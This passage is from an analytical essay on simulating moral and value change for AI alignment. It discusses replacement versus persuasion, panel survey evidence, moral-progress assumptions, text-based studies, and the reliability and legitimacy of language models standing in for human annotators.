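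Freedman's limit on how far a jury can fall behind deliberately does not distinguish between replacement and persuasion, but the two call for different measures from a developer. Under replacement, a living juror's weights stay correct, and the developer only has to recruit newcomers. Under persuasion, the weights of 8% of the old jurors no longer fit them, and the developer can't tell which jurors these are without asking again.

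The difference between replacement and persuasion matters even more for prediction. If young newcomers with 70% support replace a fifth of the original population at each step, support rises from 30% to 38%, 46%, 54%, 62% and 70%, and then stops. A straight-line forecast would be right up to 70% but would then predict 78%. Someone who knew that replacement was causing the rise could have predicted the limit from the newcomers' answers at the start. If persuasion were causing it, the limit could not be predicted from those answers.

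Existing simulations mostly assume that values change through one process, either new people replacing old ones or individuals changing their minds, and don't test the other. Freedman draws new annotators for each century, which amounts to complete replacement. In PG-Coevolve, Qiu and colleagues retrain a single simulated human for each century in turn, as if one person had lived through them all and kept changing their mind.

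#### What repeated interviews show

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared the two processes using people whom the General Social Survey interviewed three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. They write $y_{it}$ for person $i$'s answer at interview $t$. If people update their views, each answer builds on the last one:

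$$y_{it} = y_{i,t-1} + v_{it}$$

If people have settled views, each answer varies around a fixed personal baseline $U_i$:

$$y_{it} = U_i + v_{it}$$

In both cases $v_{it}$ is whatever is new at that interview, such as a recent news story or a careless reply. It carries over to later answers only if people update, in which case the second answer should predict the third better than the first does. If views are settled, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well.

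One question was whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all the changes were temporary, about half of the 257, or 129 people, should have kept the new answer at the third interview. In fact, 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. This may be too low. If the temporary changers split evenly, 37 people, or 1.6% of the sample, must have changed lastingly for the total to reach 147 (37 plus half of the other 220). Either way, most of the apparent changes of mind were temporary.

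Of the 183 questions and scales, 75 showed no sign of lasting change, and most of the rest showed little. Lasting change was more common among younger people on 14 of the 22 items where age made a consistent difference. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reanalyzed the same interviews with a different statistical method. A model in which people's views are settled fit better in 71% of 536 datasets, a model in which people update their views fit better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive.

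These results favor replacement as the default, but small rates of persuasion add up. If a net 1% of people move toward a reform every two years, support rises by 8 points in 16 years, as much as in the replacement example. Vaisey and Kiley also note that their method can't measure what share of people changed, and that views that stayed settled for four years might still shift if circumstances changed.

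The process also differs between issues. American support for both gay marriage and legal marijuana rose considerably. Kiley and Vaisey found that many people had changed their minds about gay marriage, while views on marijuana had changed mainly through replacement. The contrast is less sharp in the later analysis, which found some updating on marijuana in at least one group of interviewees. A simulation that applied one process to every topic would still be wrong about some.

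Sociologists have disputed how far adults change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six long-running panels and argues that short panels miss lasting changes after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the disagreement to researchers asking whether people change rather than how much. Another version of its abstract describes a convergence on low rates of lasting change in adulthood, with occasional large shifts.

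If most views settle early, simulations of value lock-in should treat age groups differently. An AI system might have little effect on a 60-year-old's opinions and much more on a 16-year-old's, which will remain in the population for decades. A model in which everyone is equally open to influence could then overstate the short-term effect and understate the long-term one.

#### Which arguments persuade

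When people change their minds, the arguments available to each side may help predict the direction. The economist Pontus Strimling told Nautilus that positions better supported by arguments about harm and fairness have an advantage. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) tested a possible reason by giving 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. The hypothesis was that arguments from care and fairness can sway everyone, while those from authority, loyalty and purity sway only conservatives. If that is right, an argument about harm could persuade more people than one about purity.

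A researcher could build this mechanism into a simulation instead of setting the change in advance. Simulated annotators would hear arguments and sometimes change their minds, more often when an argument appealed to something they cared about. The arguments would then determine the direction of change, which researchers could check against polls and might find to be wrong. The recent fall in American support for same-sex marriage would be a hard case, because the harm and fairness arguments for same-sex marriage had not gone away.

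Strimling adds that the process can't work unless people discuss the issue. This suggests that an AI assistant could slow change by steering users away from contested moral topics, even if it promoted no view. The simulations described so far leave out this form of influence.

### Only one history

Researchers who study moral change have only one human history to observe. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they discuss reinforcement learning, which would need many trajectories to learn from, so they conclude that using it would require realistic synthetic data.

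The nine centuries are also not independent cases, because each century's values grew out of those of the century before. Changes on different topics may share a cause too. If declining religious authority changed views on blasphemy, divorce and witchcraft, correctly predicting all three changes is closer to passing one test than three.

Some values that change at random will appear to have a direction. *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) describes an imaginary culture with 26 values, each between −1 and +1, that drift at random. If each value takes eight steps, one for each move between nine centuries, and is equally likely to go up or down each time, the chance that at least six of the steps go the same way is 29%. About seven or eight of the 26 values would seem to have a fairly steady trend, and a historian could probably find a plausible explanation for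 each.

Whether a forecast helps depends on how strong the real trend is compared with the random movement. Suppose a value moves by $d$ at each step, plus a random amount with variance $\sigma^2$. A forecast of no change has an average squared error of $d^2 + \sigma^2$. A straight line through the last two points has an average squared error of $2\sigma^2$, because its error includes both the last random movement and the next one. The straight line is better only if $d$ is larger than $\sigma$, and with no trend it doubles the average squared error.

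Gallup's figures on same-sex marriage illustrate the risk. A straight line through the 2016 and 2022 results predicts 78% support in 2026. Assuming no change after 2022 gives 71%, which is closer to the actual 65%.

Repeated use makes the shortage of history worse. Every method on ProgressGym's public leaderboard is tested on the same nine centuries, so researchers who keep adjusting a method until its score improves may fit it to the details of that one sequence. They could guard against this by also testing the method on invented histories, including some with steady trends, some with reversals and some with no direction. If a method confidently predicts progress in a history with no direction, it has a fault that the real record might never reveal.

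Other cultures offer more examples of moral change, although these are not fully independent because trade, conquest and migration have connected the cultures. ProgressGym's text is nearly all in English, so for now it mainly records one tradition.

### Later is not always better

Qiu and colleagues cite Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell's book *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) for the idea of progress as improvement, but describe their approach as strictly value-neutral because it makes no assumption about the direction of progress. It is neutral in that no researcher specifies which values are good. This is an advantage over hand-chosen targets, which would build the researcher's own morality into the test. But ProgressGym's scoring rule still treats later values as better. It would count both the rise in American support for same-sex marriage up to 2022 and the fall from then to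 2026 as progress.

Some strong examples support the optimistic view that values tend to improve over time. Schwitzgebel notes that many cultures once celebrated aggressive warfare, which people now widely condemn, and that slavery and genocide are also much less accepted than they were. Perhaps education, contact between cultures and centuries of moral argument slowly help people recognize bad ideas. If so, later values are on average a reasonable guide to better ones.

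A skeptic would reply that people who accept the values of their own time will naturally judge earlier values by that standard and find them worse. Someone raised in ancient Sparta would think modern societies had gone wrong. The reply is not quite decisive because, as Schwitzgebel observes, people in every age also complain that the young fall short of an imagined past. Still, it means agreement with present-day values can't by itself be evidence of progress.

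Schwitzgebel proposes a way to test the two views. If history bends toward justice, cultures far from certain values should tend to move toward them, with setbacks, and cultures already close to them should tend to stay close. If values drift at random, no value should be especially hard to leave, and trends in different cultures should go in both directions. The test would require a survey of moral values across many cultures and several centuries, which Schwitzgebel admits would be difficult to do well.

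A positive result would be evidence against random drift, but it would not show that the values that attract societies are morally right. A value could attract societies because it makes them rich, or because powerful countries spread it. To call the change progress, we would still need reasons, other than the value's success, to think it is better. Such reasons are easy to give for the abolition of slavery, but people still disagree about many of the other changes from one century to another.

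A researcher can avoid most of this difficulty by reporting similarity to later values only as predictive accuracy. Any claim about progress would then need a separate argument for each topic. Developers could also accept that a method predicted a change correctly and still decide not to align an AI system with that change.

### Evidence from old books

Studies of moral language provide evidence about the direction and rough timing of past change without depending on a simulation. Leach and colleagues measured how closely 84 words for people, animals and parts of nature were associated with words of concern, such as "compassion", compared with words of indifference, such as "neglect". They used embeddings for each decade from the 1830s to the 1990s, trained on a collection of about 6% of all books published in English.

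The association with concern grew over time, and it grew more for marginalized groups, such as beggars and the unemployed, than for family members and allies. The growth remained after Leach and colleagues allowed for a general increase in positive language, and they found similar trends in fiction and in a separate collection of American texts. However, the trends were modest and usually smaller than the differences between groups.

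A simulation of the same period should be consistent with these results. In Freedman's cohorts, the average care weight rises from century to century. But a single care weight represents only how much a person cares about harm, not whose harm they care about. An annotator from 1830 might care deeply about family and hardly at all about beggars. A researcher would need at least two weights to represent the change that Leach and colleagues found, one for people close to the annotator and one for everybody else.

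Xie and colleagues instead followed individual ideas. They found that "slavery" begins near the border between virtue and vice around 1800 and moves steadily toward vice, with a drop around the American Civil War. "Democracy" moves from a negative association with subversion to a positive one with fairness. A simulated 1810 cohort that regarded democracy as plainly fair would fit this record badly, so a researcher could use such curves to look for modern attitudes that have leaked into a period-trained model.

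These studies track words, whose meanings can change. "Gay" came to denote homosexuality only in the 1930s, so its earlier curve doesn't measure attitudes to gay people. Leach and colleagues kept only words that were present in every decade they compared, which excludes concepts that arrived later. Text studies therefore have difficulty with new moral ideas, as the simulations do.

The link from language to belief is also uncertain. Xie and colleagues compared their results for the 1990s with a 2013 survey that asked people in 40 countries about eight topics, including divorce and gambling. The correlation was 0.43 for whether people saw a topic as a moral issue and 0.48 for whether they found it acceptable. Neither correlation is significant at the 5% level, which requires about 0.71 with only eight topics. Leach and colleagues call their conclusion about beliefs tentative, because changes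 in embeddings do not correspond strongly to changes in what people report.

In a third study of this kind, part of ProgressGym, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate a sample of historical texts for five values, including religion and democracy, then trained a program on those ratings to rate the rest. The religion ratings peak in the 16th century and fall sharply after the 17th, as expected from the Reformation and the Enlightenment. But for texts from the 19th and 21st centuries, the program predicted GPT-4's religion ratings less accurately than a constant guess would have. The mix of sources also changes over time, which may explain some of the decline.

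Agreement between a simulation and a text study is most informative when the two rest on different assumptions. Xie and colleagues sort words by moral foundations, so their results cannot confirm that the foundations were the right dimensions for Freedman's annotators. A period-trained model's training data may include many of the books that Leach and colleagues analyzed, in which case a match would mainly show that the model had learned from those books. Court records or private letters outside the training data would be a more independent check.

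## When simulated people stand in for real ones

A test on simulated annotators produces the same kinds of results as a consultation of real people, namely choices, fitted weights and a winning response. Evidence that a method works on the annotators can therefore be mistaken for evidence of what real people want. In Freedman's simulation, the fitted weights ranked responses much as the true weights of the 20th-century annotators did. This supports a claim about the fitting, whether or not any real person shared the annotators' preferences. To claim that people in 1950 would have wanted the winning response, a researcher would also have to show that those people judged responses as the simulated annotators do.

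Researchers also have practical reasons to substitute simulated people for real ones. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 papers and commercial products that explored replacing human participants with language models. Ten were in favor, five were mixed and one was critical. Fourteen mentioned speed as a reason, and one paper estimated that a model costs about a thirtieth as much as workers on a standard online platform.

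Some of these proposals concern AI development, where participants' answers help decide how a system will behave. Agnew and colleagues list value lock-in as one obstacle to replacing people in this work. For example, a model trained on text from before 2018 would miss how social media users' privacy concerns changed after March of that year. A developer who replaced living annotators with such a model would get feedback that still reflected the earlier concerns.

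### Three senses of "representative"

Freedman wants a jury to be representative of the people its decision affects. "Representative" can mean at least three things. A jury may match the population statistically, with the same opinions in the same proportions. Its answers and reasons may be recognizable to the population's members as ones people like them might give. Or it may be authorized to speak for them, because they chose it and can correct or dismiss it.

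A stand-in often has one of these properties but lacks another. A pollster's random sample is statistically like the public, but nobody has authorized it to pass laws. An elected parliament has that authority, although its members are usually older and richer than their voters. Coal miners may recognize themselves in a novel even though they didn't choose its author and its characters aren't statistically representative of miners.

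A simulation could match every poll and still resemble the real population only statistically. For example, 60% of a simulated cohort might oppose divorce, as 60% of the real population did, but give reasons that no real opponent would have given. Researchers can check the percentages against surveys, but only members of the group can say whether they recognize themselves in the simulation. Even if the reasons were right, the simulation would have no authority to speak for the group, because that requires a procedure for giving and withdrawing consent.

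### Matching the numbers

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, an early large study of statistical likeness, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 questions from Pew Research opinion polls to nine models that are now several generations old. They compared the models' answers with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it. Their measure of similarity is 1 when two sets of answers match exactly, and it is lower the further opinion would have to move along the answer scale to turn one set into the other.

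All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any of the models was. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Telling a model which group to speak for helped only modestly, and the models still matched some groups better than others.

Training on human feedback seems to have made the match worse. OpenAI's davinci, which had no such training, scored 0.774 for liberals and 0.772 for very conservative people. The later text-davinci-003, trained on human feedback, scored 0.721 and 0.661. All the models matched some groups poorly, including people over 65, and OpenAI had reported that almost none of its annotators were that old. OpenAI has not published the data behind its commercial models, so this doesn't prove that the choice of annotators caused the mismatch.

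Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the models the characteristics of real participants in the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, and asked how each person had answered. They compared the predictions with a lookup table of the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics.

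On the American questions, the models at best matched the table's accuracy. On the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries, they were 11–22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline. Their answers also depended far more on group membership than real people's answers do. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in how much confidence Americans have in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in a model's answers. Larger models exaggerated the effect of group membership at least as much as the smallest one.

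This fault matters for juries even when the overall average is right. Suppose 60% of progressives and 40% of traditionalists support a policy, while a simulation puts the figures at 80% and 20%. In a population with equal numbers of each, support is 50% either way. Now take a jury of 20 progressives and 10 traditionalists, and another with the numbers reversed:

| | 20 progressives, 10 traditionalists | 10 progressives, 20 traditionalists |
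|---|---|---|
| Votes in favor, real opinions | 16 | 14 |
| Votes in favor, simulated opinions | 18 | 12 |

Changing the jury's members shifts two votes in reality and six in the simulation, so a researcher who used prompted models as jurors could greatly overestimate how much the choice of jurors matters.

Longer descriptions of a person don't reliably help. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, gave two models up to eight facts about each American participant, such as age, religion and occupation. They compared more than 70,000 answers with those the models gave without a description. The descriptions produced no clear overall gain and often made the answers worse. The largest distortions were in a few questions and in underrepresented groups. But both models were small and answered each question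 only once per person.

Language is another obstacle. *Plausible but Not Valid*, a 2026 audit of synthetic survey respondents, notes that measurement invariance can also fail between two language versions of a survey, and their scores are then not directly comparable. Surveying a model in Lithuanian when it was trained mostly on English adds a second source of mismatch. A similar problem arises when a simulated Tudor annotator answers in modern English.

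#### The case for simulation

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, accept that simulations have serious faults, including too little diversity and a tendency to please the user, but think these faults can be fixed. They cite a study by Hewitt and colleagues of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the experiments' average effects, after adjusting for measurement error, while members of the public predicted 84%.

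This is compatible with the poor results for individuals. An average effect is how far a message shifts opinion across a whole sample, so a model can predict it without knowing who holds which view. Anthis and colleagues report that accuracy dropped substantially when models predicted results for particular groups. They also note that Hewitt and colleagues did not separately report the results that people found hard to predict, where a simulation would be most useful.

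Anthis and colleagues recommend giving a model much more than demographic labels. In a study by Park and colleagues, 1,052 people each gave a long interview, and a model used the transcript to answer surveys in that person's place. It predicted their answers 85% as well as their own answers from two weeks earlier did. Developers could interview living jurors in the same way. For historical annotators, the nearest equivalent to an interview is a long diary or a large collection of letters, which very few people left.

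#### Calibrating against real people

Researchers can correct the average of simulated answers with a sample of real ones, as they can with predicted survey answers. Broska and colleagues, whom Anthis and colleagues cite, call this a mixed subjects design. How much the simulation adds depends on how well it predicts individuals. Let $n$ be the number of real people, drawn at random from the population, and $\rho$ the correlation between their real and simulated answers. With the usual linear correction and a very large number of simulated answers, the combined data estimate a population average about as precisely as

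$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

real answers would. If $n$ is 300, a correlation of 0.3 makes the sample worth about 330 people, and a correlation of 0.8 makes it worth about 830. Since Chen and colleagues found that models predict individuals no better than simple statistical methods do, a researcher should check whether a lookup table would give the same gain for less money.

The real answers have to come from the population being simulated. For the 1970s, researchers can use the General Social Survey. For 1850, there are no real answers, so $n$ is zero, and adding simulated answers can't make up for that. A researcher could measure a simulation's error for 1940 and apply the same correction to 1850, but would have to assume that the error was the same in both years.

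### Would people recognize themselves?

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested whether models answer as members of a group do or as outsiders imagine they would. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others as they thought a member of another group would. Four models from 2023 answered in the role of each group, with 100 answers per question.

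One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society. The researchers used six measures of similarity for each of the four models, for a total of 24 comparisons per identity. When a model played a person with impaired vision, its answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of the 24. This was true in 16 comparisons for a non-binary person and 23 for a White person. On immigration, GPT-4 playing a person with impaired vision talked about being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. People with impaired vision have political opinions that aren't about their eyesight, but a sighted person might expect an answer like this.

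Wang and colleagues attribute this to training on online text, which rarely states who wrote it. When a text does name a group, the author is often an outsider. The models also made groups look more uniform than they are. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, the GPT models' 100 answers typically fell into only three. Making GPT-4's output more random turned it into nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's. Using names associated with Black Americans worked better than the label "Black person", but did not remove the problem.

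In tasks closer to annotation, such as explaining whether a message is offensive, Wang and colleagues found no such misportrayal, because the assigned identity made little difference to the answers. This is only partly reassuring for simulated annotators, since a role that hardly changes a model's judgments can't represent different values either.

The explanation suggests a problem with historical roles, because hardly anyone in 1550 described themselves as a person of the 16th century. Text that uses the label comes almost entirely from later writers, so a modern model asked to play a Tudor farmer is likely to draw on outsiders' portrayals in textbooks and historical novels. A period-trained model avoids these later portrayals, but surviving text comes mostly from the educated elite, so the servants it simulates may still talk as their employers described them.

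Researchers can test whether living people recognize their group in a simulation by mixing real and simulated answers and asking members of the group to tell them apart. People from the past cannot take this test or correct how a model portrays them. Historians can reject answers that conflict with the sources, but they are outsiders to the period too, and they may have little to compare the answers with when the people being simulated left no writing.

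### Simulated voices persuade

People may believe a simulated voice whether or not it is accurate. Yakura and colleagues prepared Talkie's moral judgments for an experiment in which 240 people in the United States and Britain talked to a language model in sessions of about 22 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned 121 of them to Talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5. Participants asked the model questions, then predicted how it would judge four practices, such as interracial marriage, and received feedback on each attempt.

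Before and after the conversations, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. People tend to think past generations were morally better, and both groups began with this belief. Among those who talked to Talkie, the average rating for people 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66, while the rating for people today barely changed. The perceived moral decline, initially 0.80 points, disappeared in this group but only shrank from 0.61 to 0.54 in the GPT-5.5 group.

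The average change was 0.79 points larger with Talkie (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15). This is 0.56 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect. Yakura and colleagues registered their main comparison in advance, so they could not have picked it after seeing the results.

This experiment measured the beliefs of living people, and it would have produced the same kind of result even if Talkie had misrepresented the views of 1930. A caricature with harsher prejudices might have changed participants' beliefs even more. The choice of topics also made a contrast likely, since Talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on 10 of the 12 practices. Participants saw Talkie's views on topics like women's work and interracial marriage, then changed their opinion of how much people in the past valued kindness and honesty.

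This influence seems to have extended beyond the period covered by Talkie's training text, which ends in 1930. When participants rated people 20 years ago, the perceived decline since then also shrank more in the Talkie group, by 0.30 points. Yakura and colleagues suggest that participants lowered their view of 1930 and then adjusted the years in between. Participants knew they were talking to a model of the past, so the label may have contributed to the effect. The researchers measured beliefs only minutes after the conversation, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

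The participants' new belief may be closer to the truth, since earlier research found little evidence that people had become less moral. But this would not show that Talkie's portrait was accurate either, because a misleading portrait can push people toward a correct conclusion. The same caution applies to a simulated jury. If its verdict is headed "what people in 1930 thought", readers may well accept it without asking how the jurors were built.

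### Who sits on the jury, and who may object

In Freedman's simulation, the choice of century can decide the outcome. On women's rights, the 16th-century jury chose the response that sets man over woman, the 20th-century jury chose the one that says women have earned the vote through their war work, and the 21st-century jury chose equal rights without conditions. Giving each century a third of the seats on the mixed jury is also a judgment about whose values should count. Chance affects the result too. When mixed juries voted on marriage by instant runoff, the most frequent winner won in only 41% of the 200 draws.

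The sliding-window jury raises the same question for a real system, because it includes people developers consulted some time ago. With a window of five steps and equal recruitment, only a fifth of the jurors come from the current step. Suppose support for a reform was 42%, 45%, 48% and 51% in the four earlier steps and is 54% now. The jury's average support is 48%, so we would expect it to reject a reform that most people now favor. Some people might welcome this as protection against passing moods, but they should know that choosing a window means deciding how much past opinion counts.

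Freedman warns that if developers make these choices without enough transparency or public input, "the appearance of democratic legitimacy could mask unrepresentative outcomes". Auditing the votes only partly protects against this, because an audit shows how a juror's reward model voted, and the person might have voted differently. An operator could also keep changing the jury until it gives the desired answer.

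Agnew and colleagues distinguish two values that participation is supposed to serve. Representation means bringing in people's interests and views and responding to them, while inclusion means giving people a share of power. Real participants can withhold their data, withdraw, complain or refuse. When a model replaces them, these powers pass to the developer or disappear.

Outside the simulation, Freedman's method would use real people, so developers could preserve some of these powers. They could show jurors how their reward models had voted and let them correct a vote or leave the jury. This would matter most on new topics. For example, someone who compared 20 responses about blasphemy and divorce might be surprised that a reward model was voting on euthanasia in their name.

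Historical jurors can do none of this, and it is hard to see who could do it for them. Historians can point out errors and descendants can object to an insulting portrayal, but the dead authorized neither group to speak for them. This is not a problem for Freedman's test, which uses past annotators only to see whether the method adapts. It would be a serious problem if a developer let a jury from three centuries decide what a deployed system tells people.

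Anthis and colleagues answer critics such as Agnew and colleagues by arguing that theory can settle only so much and that researchers have to test simulations empirically. This is a good reply to the practical objections, such as false statements and poor coverage of minority opinions, which Agnew and colleagues agree better models might overcome. But it doesn't answer the objection about power, because even a perfect prediction of someone's vote is not a vote. Anthis and colleagues mainly discuss how researchers could build accurate simulations, and only briefly whether they should.

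### What each reply defends

The most modest reply is to use simulated people only for pilot studies. Anthis and colleagues consider current models good enough for pilots and exploratory work, and Wang and colleagues accept that there may be good reasons to supplement human participants in this way. On this view, researchers can use simulated cohorts to find faults in a program, choose between questions or estimate how many people a later study needs. Mistakes at this stage do relatively little harm if a study with real people follows. A developer could, for example, use simulated cohorts from three centuries to narrow ten alignment methods to two, then test those two on living annotators who return every year.

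Calibration supports a stronger use of simulated people, estimating average opinion in a population from which researchers have a real sample. Researchers can do this for living people and, for some questions, for the decades since polling began. To estimate average opinion in a subgroup, they need enough real answers from that subgroup.

Anthis and colleagues reply more broadly that simulation is a promising method with fixable faults. They defend using it for exploration now, and for complete studies later in areas where models have correctly predicted new results. They count studies that would be impossible with human participants among the hardest applications, and suggest validating parts of them through studies that are possible. A study of annotators from 1870 is one of these hard cases. Researchers could first apply the same technique to the 1970s, hide the survey answers from the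 model and see how well it predicts them. If it did well, they would have reason to take the 1870 cohort more seriously as a hypothesis about what people thought, though they still could not treat its answers as those people's own.
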